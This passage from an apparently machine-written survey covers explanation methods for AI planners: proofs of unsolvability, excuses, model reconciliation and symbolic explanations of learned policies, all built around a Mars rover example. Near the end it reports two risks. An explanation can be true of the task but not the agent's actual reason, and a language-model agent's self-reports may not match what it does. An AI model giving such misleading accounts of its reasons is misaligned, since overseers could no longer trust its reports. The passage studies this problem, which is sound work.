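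Another group of tasks involves mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. In one, a match burns for 5 seconds, each repair takes 2 seconds, and the agent has only one free hand. A person can see at once that one match is not enough for three fuses. Yet none of the six methods solved more than three of the nine tasks in this group. Their searches do not use the counting argument that a person would, so even a successful proof may be a poor explanation.

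### Excuses

One kind of explanation for people is an excuse, a small change to the task that would make it solvable. Chakraborti and colleagues credit the idea to Göbelbecker and colleagues, who in 2010 treated the search for such a change as a planning problem. Each change acts like an extra action, and giving it a cost lets the system prefer some excuses to others.

Two excuses work for the closed-track rover:

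- With 11 units of charge, it can collect both items and return over the ridge.
- With the track between L and C open, it can follow the original five-step plan for 10 units.

In PDDL, the second excuse needs only one new line, because a track open in either direction is enough. If only the direction from L to C is open, the rover can visit the crater first. A program that looks for the smallest change would therefore propose reopening the track in one direction, although clearing the rockfall would reopen both. The modeler would need to specify that the two lines must be added together.

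The choice of permitted changes matters even more for facts in the goal. Having the ridge sample already on board at the start would make the task much easier, but it would be useless as an excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues look for changes to static facts, which no action alters, such as tracks. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes excuses more broadly as changes to starting values or to some conditions in the domain model, a definition that would also cover an extra unit of charge.

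An excuse describes a change in circumstances that would make the same goals achievable, whereas a minimal conflict shows which goals cannot be achieved together under the present circumstances. Which is more useful depends on what the operator can control. For example, an operator whose rover is already on Mars cannot fit a bigger battery but can give up the photo.

### Simplifying the model until the failure is visible

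*Why Couldn't You do that?*, by Sreedharan and colleagues, argues that excuses identify what to change but don't give an intuitive reason for the failure. Their method looks for a simpler version of the task that is still unsolvable, then identifies the first subgoal the agent cannot reach.

If a fact or quantity is left out of the model, along with every precondition and effect that mentions it, every plan for the full model still works in the simpler one. So if the simpler model has no solution, the full model has none either, and the omitted details cannot be the reason.

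If the model ignores charge, the closed-track task becomes solvable, because the rover can return over the ridge. The shortage of charge is therefore an essential part of the failure. The task also becomes solvable if the model ignores which tracks are open, or if it ignores the rover's position, since then only the sample and the photo use charge, for a total of 3 units. The only details one can omit without making the task solvable are the photos of the lander and the ridge. A realistic model might include radio links, camera settings and dozens of other sites, and a simplified version of it could be much easier to read.

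Subgoals show where the attempt breaks down. Even if charge is ignored, the only open track into the lander comes from the ridge. Every plan must therefore bring the rover to the ridge with both the sample and the crater photo before it can finish. Restoring the charge limit gives:

| Subgoal | Most charge the rover can have left |
|---|---|
| Reach the ridge | 8 |
| Reach the crater | 6 |
| Be at the ridge with the sample and the crater photo | 1 |
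| Be at the lander with the sample and the crater photo | Impossible |

The system could therefore name the return to the lander as the first subgoal that the rover cannot reach. This explanation is easy to follow, but it may draw too much attention to the last drive. Saving 1 unit anywhere else on the trip would also make the return possible.

The method can also explain why no plan follows a user's advice. If the track is open but the operator advises the rover to avoid it, the 10-unit task becomes unsolvable for the same reason as when the track is closed. A complete alternative plan is an extreme form of advice that allows only one sequence of actions. *Why Couldn't You do that?* suggests that people may be more comfortable giving advice than writing such a plan.

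Sarwar applies a similar idea to hybrid systems, dividing an unsolvable task at waypoints that the system must pass to reach the goal. A program finds these waypoints by computing the longest ordered list of items that several sequences share (the longest-common-subsequence problem). It then produces the explanation by analysing which states are reachable. Another of Sarwar's methods looks for the equivalent of a minimal conflict among numerical constraints.

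### Proof and readability

The rover's certificate fits in a small table, but a decision diagram for a large task may be unreadable. Chakraborti and colleagues consider certificates unsuitable for end users, though useful for debugging by the people who write domain models and planners. An operator may accept that a certificate is correct and still not know what to change.

Excuses have the opposite weakness. It is easy to check that an excuse works, by having a planner solve the changed task and a validator check the plan, but this does not prove that the original task was unsolvable. Suppose the track is open and a faulty planner misses both 10-unit loops. The system might offer one more unit of charge as an excuse, and a validator would accept the resulting plan for 11 units, although the rover never needed the extra unit.

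Even if the original task is unsolvable, an excuse does not rule out other causes or remedies. An operator told only about the battery may not realise that clearing the track would also help.

A simplified model could give the operator both a proof and a readable explanation. If the model is small enough, a person can read it, and a certificate that it has no solution also covers the full task, because leaving out details never removes a plan. The operator would still need to know that the program had only left out details.

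## Explaining a plan by correcting the reader's model

Causal chains, alternative plans, conflicts and excuses all draw on the planner's domain model, which may differ from the reader's. Suppose the operator of the closed-track rover wants only a crater photo and the rover's return. The planner sends the rover out and back over the ridge for 9 units. The operator has not heard about the rockfall and expects a direct trip for 7. A causal chain would show that driving to the ridge lets the rover go on to the crater, but this doesn't help an operator who thinks there is a shorter way.

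Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. A person judges a plan by their own model of the task, so a plan that is optimal in the agent's model can look wasteful or impossible to them. They argue that the explanation should give the differences between the two models that account for this. An agent could instead change its plan to match the person's expectations, but it might then have to accept a suboptimal plan, and sometimes no acceptable plan exists, as when the operator expects the rover to use the blocked track.

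### The formal problem

Chakraborti and colleagues break each model M into a set Γ(M) of single statements, such as "the track from L to C is open at the start" or "sampling costs 2". Let M_A be the agent's model, M_H the human's model and π a plan that is optimal in M_A. An explanation is a set of edits to M_H, each of which adds or removes one statement. The edits produce an updated model M̂ and must meet two conditions:

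1. Every added statement is in Γ(M_A), and no removed statement is.
2. The plan is closer to optimal than before: C(π, M̂) − C\*(M̂) < C(π, M_H) − C\*(M_H).

Here C(π, M) is the cost of π in model M (infinite if π is invalid in M), and C\*(M) is the cost of an optimal plan in M. An explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero, so that π is optimal in the human's updated model.

The difference in cost for the rover is initially 9 − 7 = 2. If a program corrects only the direction from L to C, the operator will expect the rover to go out over the ridge and come straight back, for 8 units. The difference falls to 1, so this edit counts as an explanation, but not a complete one. Correcting both directions brings the difference to zero. It is simpler to treat the closed track as one correction, except where the two directions matter.

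### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the operator also thinks that sampling the ridge takes 1 unit, when it really takes 2. The two models now differ in two ways, and only the closed track matters for the photo. Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which treat these differences as follows:

| Kind | What it contains | Is the plan sure to be optimal afterwards? | Can learning more of the agent's model undo it? | For the rover |
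|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | No | Closed track and sampling cost |
| Plan patch | Differences in the plan's own actions | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | Closed track |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so | Yes | No | Closed track |

The plan patch is empty because the operator is right about every drive in the plan but mistaken about one the plan avoids. Running VAL on the operator's model would not help either. VAL would accept the plan, since it needs 9 units and the battery holds 10, but the operator would still wonder why the rover did not take the shorter route.

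A model patch is easy to compute but can make the relevant fact hard to find among hundreds of others. A minimally complete explanation leaves out everything the person does not need. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to schools teaching Newtonian physics before relativity.

### How a true statement can undo an explanation

Their main example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot has to carry a block to another place, so it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know the design expects it to skip the tuck. The person's model lacks three facts:

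- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The first fact alone is a minimally complete explanation, because it makes the tuck necessary. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch as a separate action, because they still think tucking affects only the arm. In their model, the robot's plan now fails when it tries to move, so the first fact no longer explains the plan, even though both facts are true.

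Chakraborti and colleagues' minimally monotonic explanation consists of the second and third facts. These make the plan optimal in the person's model, and it stays optimal if they later learn the first fact. Until then, they may think the robot could just as well crouch without tucking its arm, because completeness requires only that no other plan be better. The first and third facts would work too, so minimally monotonic explanations are not always unique, and a minimally complete explanation, although never larger than a minimally monotonic one, need not be part of any particular one.

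This guarantee covers only one plan for one task. If the rover's operator later asks for the ridge sample as well, the trip needs 11 units. An operator who still thinks sampling takes 1 unit would expect 10 to be enough and need another explanation.

### Searching through possible corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues' program tests the human's model unchanged, then with single corrections, then with pairs, and so on. For each version, a planner computes the lowest possible plan cost, and the program stops when the agent's plan costs no more than that. Among sets of the same size, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the human would expect. The closed track affects a drive that the operator expects, so the program tries that correction before the one about the sampling cost.

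The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the agent's model and adds the person's mistakes to it. It looks for the largest set of mistakes the person can keep without any combination of them making the plan suboptimal, and the explanation corrects the rest. In the rover example, the person can keep the wrong sampling cost, but the mistaken belief that the track is open needs correcting. Once a set of mistakes makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it.

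Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on problems where they had created the human's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In four rover problems with ten differences each, one or two corrections were enough for either kind of explanation. The minimally complete explanations took 13 to 105 seconds to find, and the monotonic ones 34 to 63 minutes. In four logistics problems with five differences each, four or five corrections were necessary, so a minimal explanation was nearly or exactly as long as the full list of differences. Search time also rises steeply with the number of differences. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

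Checking optimality takes most of the computation. A faster version replaces that check with three tests: the plan must be valid in the changed model, its cost must have fallen or the person's expected plan must have become invalid, and every action must contribute a causal link. These tests can accept an explanation with too few corrections. If only the direction from L to C is corrected, the ridge plan passes all three, even though the operator's model still allows an 8-unit trip. In two of the logistics problems, the faster version returned three corrections where the exact search needed five, so its explanations were incomplete.

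### Complexity and faster methods

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) showed that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For problems in this class, the question is whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of corrections, and each response is a lower-cost plan that might still work after the corrections. The class contains NP, and most computer scientists think it is strictly larger.

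*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) replaces the search with logic. It writes both models as propositional formulas with a variable for every fact and action at every time step. A plan's cost is its number of actions, so a valid plan with n actions is optimal if the formulas rule out reaching the goal in fewer than n steps. The task is to find the fewest statements from the agent's model needed to prove, in the human's model, that the plan is optimal.

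Their method uses the relation between conflicts and correction sets that Eifler's and Fouilhé's teams applied to goals. It collects groups of statements such that every explanation must include at least one statement from each group. In each round, it picks a smallest set that includes a statement from every group found so far (a minimum hitting set) and uses a logic solver to check whether that set is enough for an explanation. If it isn't, the method uses the failure to find a new group.

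The ridge plan has five actions. Counting the two directions of the track separately, the method could proceed like this:

1. With no corrections, the solver finds a shorter plan. The program adds as many of the agent's statements as it can while some shorter plan survives. It can add everything except the closure from L to C, so every explanation must include that closure.
2. With this correction, the solver finds a four-action plan that goes out over the ridge and returns directly. In the same way, the program works out that every explanation must also include the closure from C to L.
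3. With both corrections, the solver proves that no shorter plan exists, and the program stops.

The resources needed for sampling are never mentioned. Before the first round, the program removes any of the operator's statements that contradict the agent's model, because anything can be proved from contradictory statements.

Vasileiou and colleagues compared their program with the 2017 search on 12 problems, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. When several preconditions and effects were missing from every action in the human's model, the 2017 search ran out of time on all 12 problems, while their program took between 0.2 and 137 seconds. When the models differed little, the two were often about equally fast. However, on one blocks problem with one precondition and one effect missing per action, their program took 125 seconds and the 2017 search took 9.5.

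Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) observe that most methods still search blindly through sets of corrections. Their paper, *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, translates the problem of choosing corrections into forms that existing planners can solve. In a Stackelberg planning problem, a leader moves first and an opposing follower responds. Here the leader chooses the corrections and the follower checks whether they work.

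### When nobody knows what the person believes

The definition requires the human's model in PDDL, but operators don't have their understanding of the task written down in that form. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that an agent would have to learn the model, and set that problem aside. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, point out that an agent has only an approximation of the model. It might base this on past interactions, and in the worst case it would start with nothing. An agent that assumes the person knows nothing may explain things they already know, while one that wrongly assumes they know about the rockfall may leave out the one fact they need.

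One remedy is a conformant explanation, which works for several possible models. Sarwar describes a 2018 method for finding them. Suppose the operator either thinks the direct track is open, or knows about the rockfall but thinks the rover can photograph the crater from the ridge. An explanation for both cases must include the facts that the track is closed and that the rover has to be at the crater to photograph it. In either case, the operator hears one thing they already knew.

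Vasileiou and colleagues' 2024 method instead gives each of the person's possible beliefs a weight, which determines how likely it is to be true from the person's point of view. For a claim φ, such as "the rover has to go over the ridge", an explanation consists of statements ε⁺ to accept and statements ε⁻ to give up, with:

P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ) and P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) > P(ε⁺).

The first condition means that accepting ε⁺ makes the claim more likely. The second means that giving up ε⁻ makes ε⁺ easier to believe. In a rover version of their small example, the operator's map shows an open track, and the operator thinks this rules out a rockfall. At first the operator gives the ridge route a probability of 50%. Accepting that there is a rockfall, and that a rockfall forces the rover over the ridge, would raise this to 100%. With the example's weights, however, the operator gives these two statements only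 about a 10% chance of both being true. If the agent also points out that the map does not rule out a rockfall, that chance rises to 50%. An agent that considered only how well the statements support the claim would miss the operator's reason for doubting them.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) presents an approach that doesn't need the human's model to be written down. According to Dung and Son's *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), this approach represents the two sides as Markov decision processes, which give the probabilities and rewards of different outcomes, and uses reinforcement learning to find explanations.

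Dung and Son's own method works through dialogue. The agent proposes a plan, perhaps with corrections to the person's model. The person can accept it, point out that a correction is unnecessary, say why the plan would fail, or offer a shorter one. Each reply reveals something about the person's model. If the operator suggests driving straight to the crater and back, the agent can check that plan and find that the first drive needs an open track. It can then mention the rockfall without having to ask about sampling.

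The dialogue ends when the person accepts the plan, even if other differences remain. In an example with toy blocks, the person corrects their idea of two actions and agrees with the plan, but is still wrong about the conditions for a third. The agent cannot detect this until a later task exposes the mistake. Dung and Son also assume that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and understand each other perfectly.

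Krarup and colleagues let users restrict the agent's model by asking contrastive questions, and do not model the user. They allow that the user's own model may change during the process, and accept that it may still differ from the agent's when the user is satisfied.

### Language models as guessers

Asking people to write down everything they believe about a task would be tedious, especially for someone who depends on a robot for everyday help. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) therefore uses a language model to predict where the person's model and the robot's differ, without building a complete model of the person's beliefs. The explanations can address disagreements about the starting situation, such as where an object is, as well as whether a plan is optimal.

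This approach works without a model of the human, but it gives up the formal test. A program can still check a suggested correction against the agent's model and discard it if it is false there. It cannot check whether the person was missing that fact or whether the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. A language model with the information that most people are unaware of the rockfall would probably suggest the right correction for the rover's operator. But if the operator was mistaken about where the rover can take photographs, that correction would be true but irrelevant, and only the operator's reply would show this.

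*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) builds model reconciliation into a Bayesian architecture for agents whose behaviour an observer can interpret. It leaves numerical experiments on the explanations to future work.

### People who do not plan perfectly

A complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the human's model, but the person still has to work out that it is optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that people can plan as well as the planner can. An operator who knows about the rockfall and every cost might still add up the costs of the routes wrongly. The operator would then need an explanation, but the two models would be identical, so there would be nothing to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors by considering the person's several best plans, or plans that are only close to optimal.

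Sarwar questions whether explanations need an optimal plan, since no program can always find one for a hybrid system. A weaker test could require that the plan be valid in the person's updated model and at least as good as the person's own suggestion. This would be easier to check, but the person might then think of a better alternative.

A long explanation also takes effort to absorb. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, divide explanations into parts and give them while the robot carries out the plan. They define three versions:

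- In the first, the plan the person expects must match the robot's plan from the beginning up to the current step, and later corrections must not disturb that match.
- In the second, only the next action has to match, on the assumption that a busy person does not look back.
- In the third, the robot's actions so far need only match the beginning of one of the person's optimal plans. To test this, a program plans once freely and once with those actions forced, then compares the costs.

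The closure of the rover's track can be explained in two parts, one for each direction. Before the rover leaves, the operator needs to know only that it cannot drive directly from L to C. The operator then expects it to go out over the ridge, take the photo and drive straight back, so the first three actions make sense. The operator doesn't need to know that the return direction is also closed until the rover is about to leave the crater.

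On five benchmark rover problems, the third version gave two to five corrections in total, averaging at most 1.5 at a time. Complete explanations given all at once contained three to six. The smaller totals are odd, because a minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. The baseline probably required a planner to return exactly the robot's plan, when it should have accepted any optimal plan. In an experiment with people, the staged explanations also compared well with explanations given all at once.

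Staging has a serious drawback if someone has to approve the plan. The rover's operator would approve a trip that seems to need 8 units and learn that it needs 9 only when the rover is at the crater, too late to cancel. If the rover carried only 8, it would be stranded. Explaining in stages suits someone working alongside a robot better than someone who must decide in advance whether it should go.

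The order of the corrections can matter even when they all come before the plan is carried out. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) give the example of Monica, whose friend Amy suggests a trip to a shopping outlet. Monica says that her car is ready, then that the rain will soon stop, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. Amy has been planning the trip as she listens and has to start again. Zakershahrak and colleagues model an explanation as a series of changes to a person's model, with a score for the effort of each change. They learned the scores from explanations that people had given, and found that people's preferences depended strongly on how the expected plan changed along the way. They conclude that people revise their expectations during an explanation rather than at the end.

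### When the person is right

Model reconciliation treats the agent's model as the standard. Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume that this model is correct and complete, and argue that the assumption is reasonable from the explaining agent's point of view. But the first condition on an explanation requires only that the corrections agree with the agent's model, which may be wrong. Suppose a new photograph shows that the rocks missed the track and the operator was right to expect a 7-unit trip. The program would still tell the operator that the rocks had hit the track. If the operator believed it, both would agree on a 9-unit plan because of the same false belief.

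An explanation can also help the operator catch such a mistake, because it identifies the exact statement that causes the disagreement. The 2017 paper notes that the person may update their own model or negotiate a change to the robot's. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak and colleagues mention that an explanation may lead to an error report. Neither paper develops a method for deciding whose model is right.

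*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can also correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. Its logic separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it can represent an agent with incomplete knowledge or false beliefs, such as the rover's planner believing the track is closed when it is open. Under the 2017 definition, the same situation would appear only as a mistake by the operator.

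A formal account still leaves open when the agent should accept a correction. An agent that accepted every correction would send the rover towards the rocks whenever an operator had an old map. Comparing the two models can show that the disagreement is about the track, but settling it requires outside evidence, such as the new photograph.

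## Symbolic explanations for agents whose own model cannot be read

Validators, causal chains and model reconciliation all need the agent's domain model in written form, which many agents lack. Suppose a learned policy now drives the rover. This policy is a neural network, trained in a simulator, that turns each camera image and battery reading directly into a command for the wheels or the arm. The simulator can compute what any command does, but it contains no written rule that a drive needs an open track. A validator therefore has no preconditions to check, and model reconciliation has nothing to compare with the operator's beliefs.

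When an agent's own model cannot be read, a program can build a small symbolic model alongside the agent, in words the user already knows, and use it to explain the agent's behaviour.

### Working out why an alternative fails

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, answer contrastive questions by running the user's complete alternative plan in the agent's own model or simulator. If the alternative fails, the program identifies a missing precondition. If it works but has a higher cost, the program describes the extra cost. The program only needs to try actions in the agent's model and observe the results, not read the model itself.

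For a plan that fails, the method has four steps:

1. The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "the track ahead is clear", with examples of states where each one holds and where it doesn't.
2. The program trains a classifier for each concept, which takes a state and returns yes or no.
3. The program runs the alternative until an action fails. Every concept absent from that state is a candidate for the missing precondition.
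4. Random walks that start from states on the two plans produce other states nearby. If the same action works in a state where a candidate is absent, that candidate can't be a precondition, and the program drops it.

Suppose the operator asks why the rover does not drive straight from the crater to the lander. In the simulator, that drive fails.

| State | Track ahead clear | In sunlight | Sample on board | Candidates left |
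|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failed drive | No | No | No | All three |
| A drive that works | Yes | Yes | No | Clear track, sunlight |
| Another drive that works | Yes | No | No | Clear track |

The answer is that the drive failed because the track ahead was not clear. If several preconditions are unmet, the program gives only one, because research suggests that people prefer selective explanations.

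### Putting a number on the explanation

Classifiers make mistakes, so dropping a candidate after a single contrary case is risky. The full method gives each candidate a probability and updates it with every sample. Let q be the probability that a concept is not a precondition, and f the share of all states in which it holds. Ignoring classifier errors, finding the concept in a state where the action works changes q to:

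q′ = qf / (qf + 1 − q).

If the confidence q that a concept is a precondition starts at 50%, one sighting of a concept that holds in 10% of states raises q to 91%. For a concept that holds in 90% of states, ten sightings raise q only to 74%, because each sighting would have been likely even if the concept were not a precondition.

The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is no more common where the action works than elsewhere. Sreedharan and colleagues also treated concepts as independent in their experiments, although they noticed that many of the concepts people supplied were correlated. The resulting figures are probably more useful for ranking candidates than as literal probabilities.

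Costs need a different kind of statement. For an action a and a set of concepts, the program looks for the lowest cost of a in any sampled state where those concepts hold. This gives statements such as "driving on loose sand costs at least 5 units". Suppose the direct track between the crater and the lander crosses loose sand, and the policy sends the rover out and back over the ridge to photograph the crater, at a cost of 9 units. The operator suggests coming straight back instead. If the program used only the facts that any drive costs at least 2 units and a photo at least 1, it could show only that the alternative costs at least 7. Adding the concept "on loose sand" raises the last drive to at least 5 and the total to at least 10, more than the policy's 9. The program looks for a small set of concepts that is enough to show this.

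These lower bounds come from samples, so they can be too high. If the rover could cross the sand for 3 units at dawn, when the ground is frozen, and no sample included a dawn drive, "at least 5" would be false.

### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and enemies, and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For *Montezuma's Revenge* they chose ten concepts per screen themselves. For Sokoban they asked 13 students to play and describe what seemed to matter, which produced 25 concepts for one variant and 38 for another. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average.

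The search found the correct precondition or cost in every case. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the costs, but only about 0.5 for three of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* questions, because the relevant concepts were common. A system that reported only explanations with confidence above 0.8, for example, would have withheld those three correct answers.

The researchers produced the plans and the alternatives by playing the games themselves. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a game's rules from a simulator, but not that it can explain the choices of a learned policy.

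In a study of preferences, 19 of 20 people found the missing precondition more useful than a message saying only which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation according to the paper's main results, but 14 did according to its appendix. A simple test would not distinguish 14 of 20 from an even split at the 5% level. People rated the explanations they chose at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 for completeness.

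In another study, 48 people played a Sokoban variant in which a switch has to be on before the box will move. Whenever someone pushed too early, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions with the most influence on a trained network's decisions. The group shown the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 for the group shown the map. The symbolic explanation had an obvious advantage because it stated the rule, while the map only highlighted an area that included the switch. The result also concerns how quickly people learned the game, not how well they understood an agent.

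### Inferring a model from answers

*Bridging the Gap* learns only the part of a model that one question needs, while *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) infers a whole action model. Its program gives the agent a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in a simulator and returns the number of steps that worked and the resulting state. The user supplies the vocabulary, and the agent supplies the names of its actions.

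There are too many possible models to guess the right one outright. An action's preconditions can require, forbid or ignore each fact, and its effects can add it, delete it or leave it unchanged. Excluding redundant combinations leaves seven possibilities for each pair of action and fact, so two actions and five facts already allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, models.

The program settles one detail at a time. To find out whether sampling makes "ridge sample on board" true, it builds two partial models that differ only on that point. It uses a planner to find a starting state and a plan for which the two models predict different results. The agent's answer eliminates at least one of them, along with every complete model that contains the same mistake. If the agent can't finish the plan, the cause may be a condition the program hasn't considered yet. The program then looks for a state in which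 the failed action works, and tests the extra facts in that state one by one.

Verma and colleagues gave agents hidden models taken from planning competitions and tried to recover the models by querying the agents. This took 17 queries for a simple robot with a gripper, 370 for a rover domain with nine actions and 535 for the card game Freecell. They also tested two simulators that return only images, using hand-written classifiers to detect the facts in them. The program recovered the correct model of Sokoban in an average of 201 queries and that of a game with locked doors in 252. A rival method that learned from random recordings sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, which made it hard to know when to stop.

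Verma and colleagues proved that their program always ends with models that behave exactly like the agent's. The proof assumes that the agent's model can be written in the user's vocabulary with simple preconditions and effects. The competition domains were certain to meet this assumption because they were already PDDL models. The rover would not meet it unless someone replaced its charge with a set of separate levels.

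### Capabilities a user can name

An agent's actions, such as turning one wheel by two degrees, may be too small for their preconditions to be worth describing. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities, which are the changes the agent can bring about by combining actions.

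Their program gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into the user's concepts. The translated state might stay at "rover at L" through hundreds of wheel commands before it changes to "rover at R". The program treats that change as a candidate capability, replaces the specific places with variables, and merges it with others of the same form. It then checks whether the agent can get from one chosen state to another, to work out when the capability is available and what it changes. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one capability it found amounted to "if the player is next to a living monster, the player can defeat it".

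Verma and colleagues tested this on four games, with agents that followed hand-written policies or used a search algorithm. In a study with 84 people, those given descriptions of capabilities were faster and more accurate at predicting how to get from one game state to another than those given descriptions of keystrokes. Part of the difference may be because the first group had fewer steps to think through.

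### The case for symbols as a shared language

All this work assumes that explanations should use symbols even when the agent doesn't. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) defend that assumption in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They leave open whether an AI system needs symbols for its own reasoning, but argue that people need them to deal with the system. Without symbols, people would have to learn the system's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw material such as images, videos and recordings of movement. Kambhampati and colleagues consider learning the representations a poor way to design our future, and exchanging raw material far too tiring for complicated tasks.

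The symbols must also be ones that people already use. A network may develop its own abstractions because they make it more efficient, but there is little reason to expect them to match human concepts. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes much of the work on explaining neural networks as producing debugging tools that point to part of an input, and contrasts this with supporting collaboration.

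A shared vocabulary also lets people give advice. An operator can say "keep off loose sand", whereas teaching the same rule by comparing recorded drives could take many recordings. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that demonstrations and images remain useful, especially for skills that are hard to put into words. Their case for a shared vocabulary is strongest for tasks that people already discuss in explicit terms, as the rover's operators do when they talk about tracks, samples and charge.

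### When a true explanation is not the reason

An explanation from a separate model can be correct about the task but wrong about why the agent acted as it did. If rocks block the track between the crater and the lander, the explanation "The direct drive would fail because the track is blocked" is true. But the network may avoid that track because it learned in training to stay off dark ground. If the rocks then shifted and cleared the track, the operator would expect the rover to take the direct route, but it would still go over the ridge.

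Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations reflect the agent's decisions only if the agent reasons correctly from the model that the program sampled. If it doesn't, they warn, the explanation could lead users to trust the agent when they shouldn't. They also point out that when the user supplies the concepts, it is easy to generate explanations that confirm what the user already believes. Their confidence figure covers only whether the stated precondition or cost is true of the sampled model.

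The query method has a similar limit, because it shows what would happen if the agent ran a given plan, not which plan the agent would choose. A capability description is closer to the agent's behaviour, since it depends on what this particular policy reaches, but it still doesn't explain the agent's choices.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An operator choosing between two routes mainly needs to know which is better, and a true statement about the track is useful however the network made its choice. Someone deciding whether to rely on the rover at a new site needs to know what determines its choices. An engineer could test the explanation by removing the rocks in the simulator. If the rover still takes the ridge, the blocked track was not the whole reason.

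Baier and colleagues mention a different approach, programmatic reinforcement learning, which aims to learn policies that people can interpret directly. If the policy is a readable program, people can read the same program that chooses the actions.

### When the user has no word for the cause

Suppose the direct drive fails because of loose sand, and the operator's list has no concept for sand. If the samples rule out every other candidate, the program in *Bridging the Gap* reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. This is valuable because many methods would return the best available answer anyway.

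But the warning depends on eliminating the incorrect candidates. If the sand lies only in the shade of the crater wall, every successful drive may be in sunlight. The program then keeps "in sunlight" as a candidate and reports that driving requires sunlight. Each further sunny drive raises the confidence in this false requirement. An operator who believed the explanation might wait for the sun to reach the track and then send the rover into the sand.

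The capability method can also fail when the user's vocabulary lacks a needed concept. Its guarantees require that the agent can move freely between any two states that look the same in that vocabulary. If the operator has no concept for charge, a rover at the ridge with 8 units looks the same as one with 1 unit. The rover can use up 7 units there by taking photographs, but it can't get them back. "Drive from R to L" would then be possible with 8 units and impossible with 1, but the description would not distinguish the two states.

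Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using a saliency map to show the user the relevant part of the scene and asking what concept is missing. Here the map might highlight the ground in front of the wheels. The program could then train a classifier for the new concept and test it like any other. If people have no concept for the cause, the system may need to teach them one, much as tutoring software does. Kambhampati and colleagues call this process vocabulary reconciliation, since two sides without shared words can't compare their models.

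### Behaviour outside the samples

*Bridging the Gap* deliberately samples only states near the two plans under discussion, which keeps the model small but limits where it applies. If the motors are warm in every sampled state, including the one where the drive failed, "motors warm" never becomes a candidate precondition. "The track was not clear" is still the right explanation of that failure, but an operator who concluded that driving requires only a clear track would be wrong when the motors are cold.

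The query method depends less on chance, because it chooses plans that separate the remaining models. It still begins from states collected on random walks, up to 60 per domain in the experiments. The capability method is certain to find every capability only as the number of recorded runs grows without limit, so a short list does not prove that the agent can do nothing else. A learned agent may also change after more training, but Verma and colleagues note that their program can query it again.

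Sampling cannot reveal what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator does not model sand, for example, every method here will describe a rover that never gets stuck. In their overview for the 2026 AAAI conference, Baier and colleagues list as an open question how an agent should account for events its model did not capture.

### Learned policies and language-model agents

The same overview describes other ways to make a learned policy readable after training, such as summarising it as symbolic rules or as a finite-state machine, a diagram of a few modes and the events that switch between them. Baier and colleagues also observe that very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning, although users can misunderstand the task or the robot just as easily in that setting.

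Language-model agents pose another problem for the query method. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reliable internal simulator could answer queries without an external one, by reporting what it predicts would happen. The inferred model would then describe the agent's assessment of itself. A language model can produce such answers fluently, but they may not match what happens when it acts. Running each plan in an external simulator would avoid this mismatch. A language model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Because the elimination procedure discards a candidate model after one conflicting answer, such an agent would require a procedure that tolerates inconsistent answers.

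## Selective, misleading and deceptive explanations

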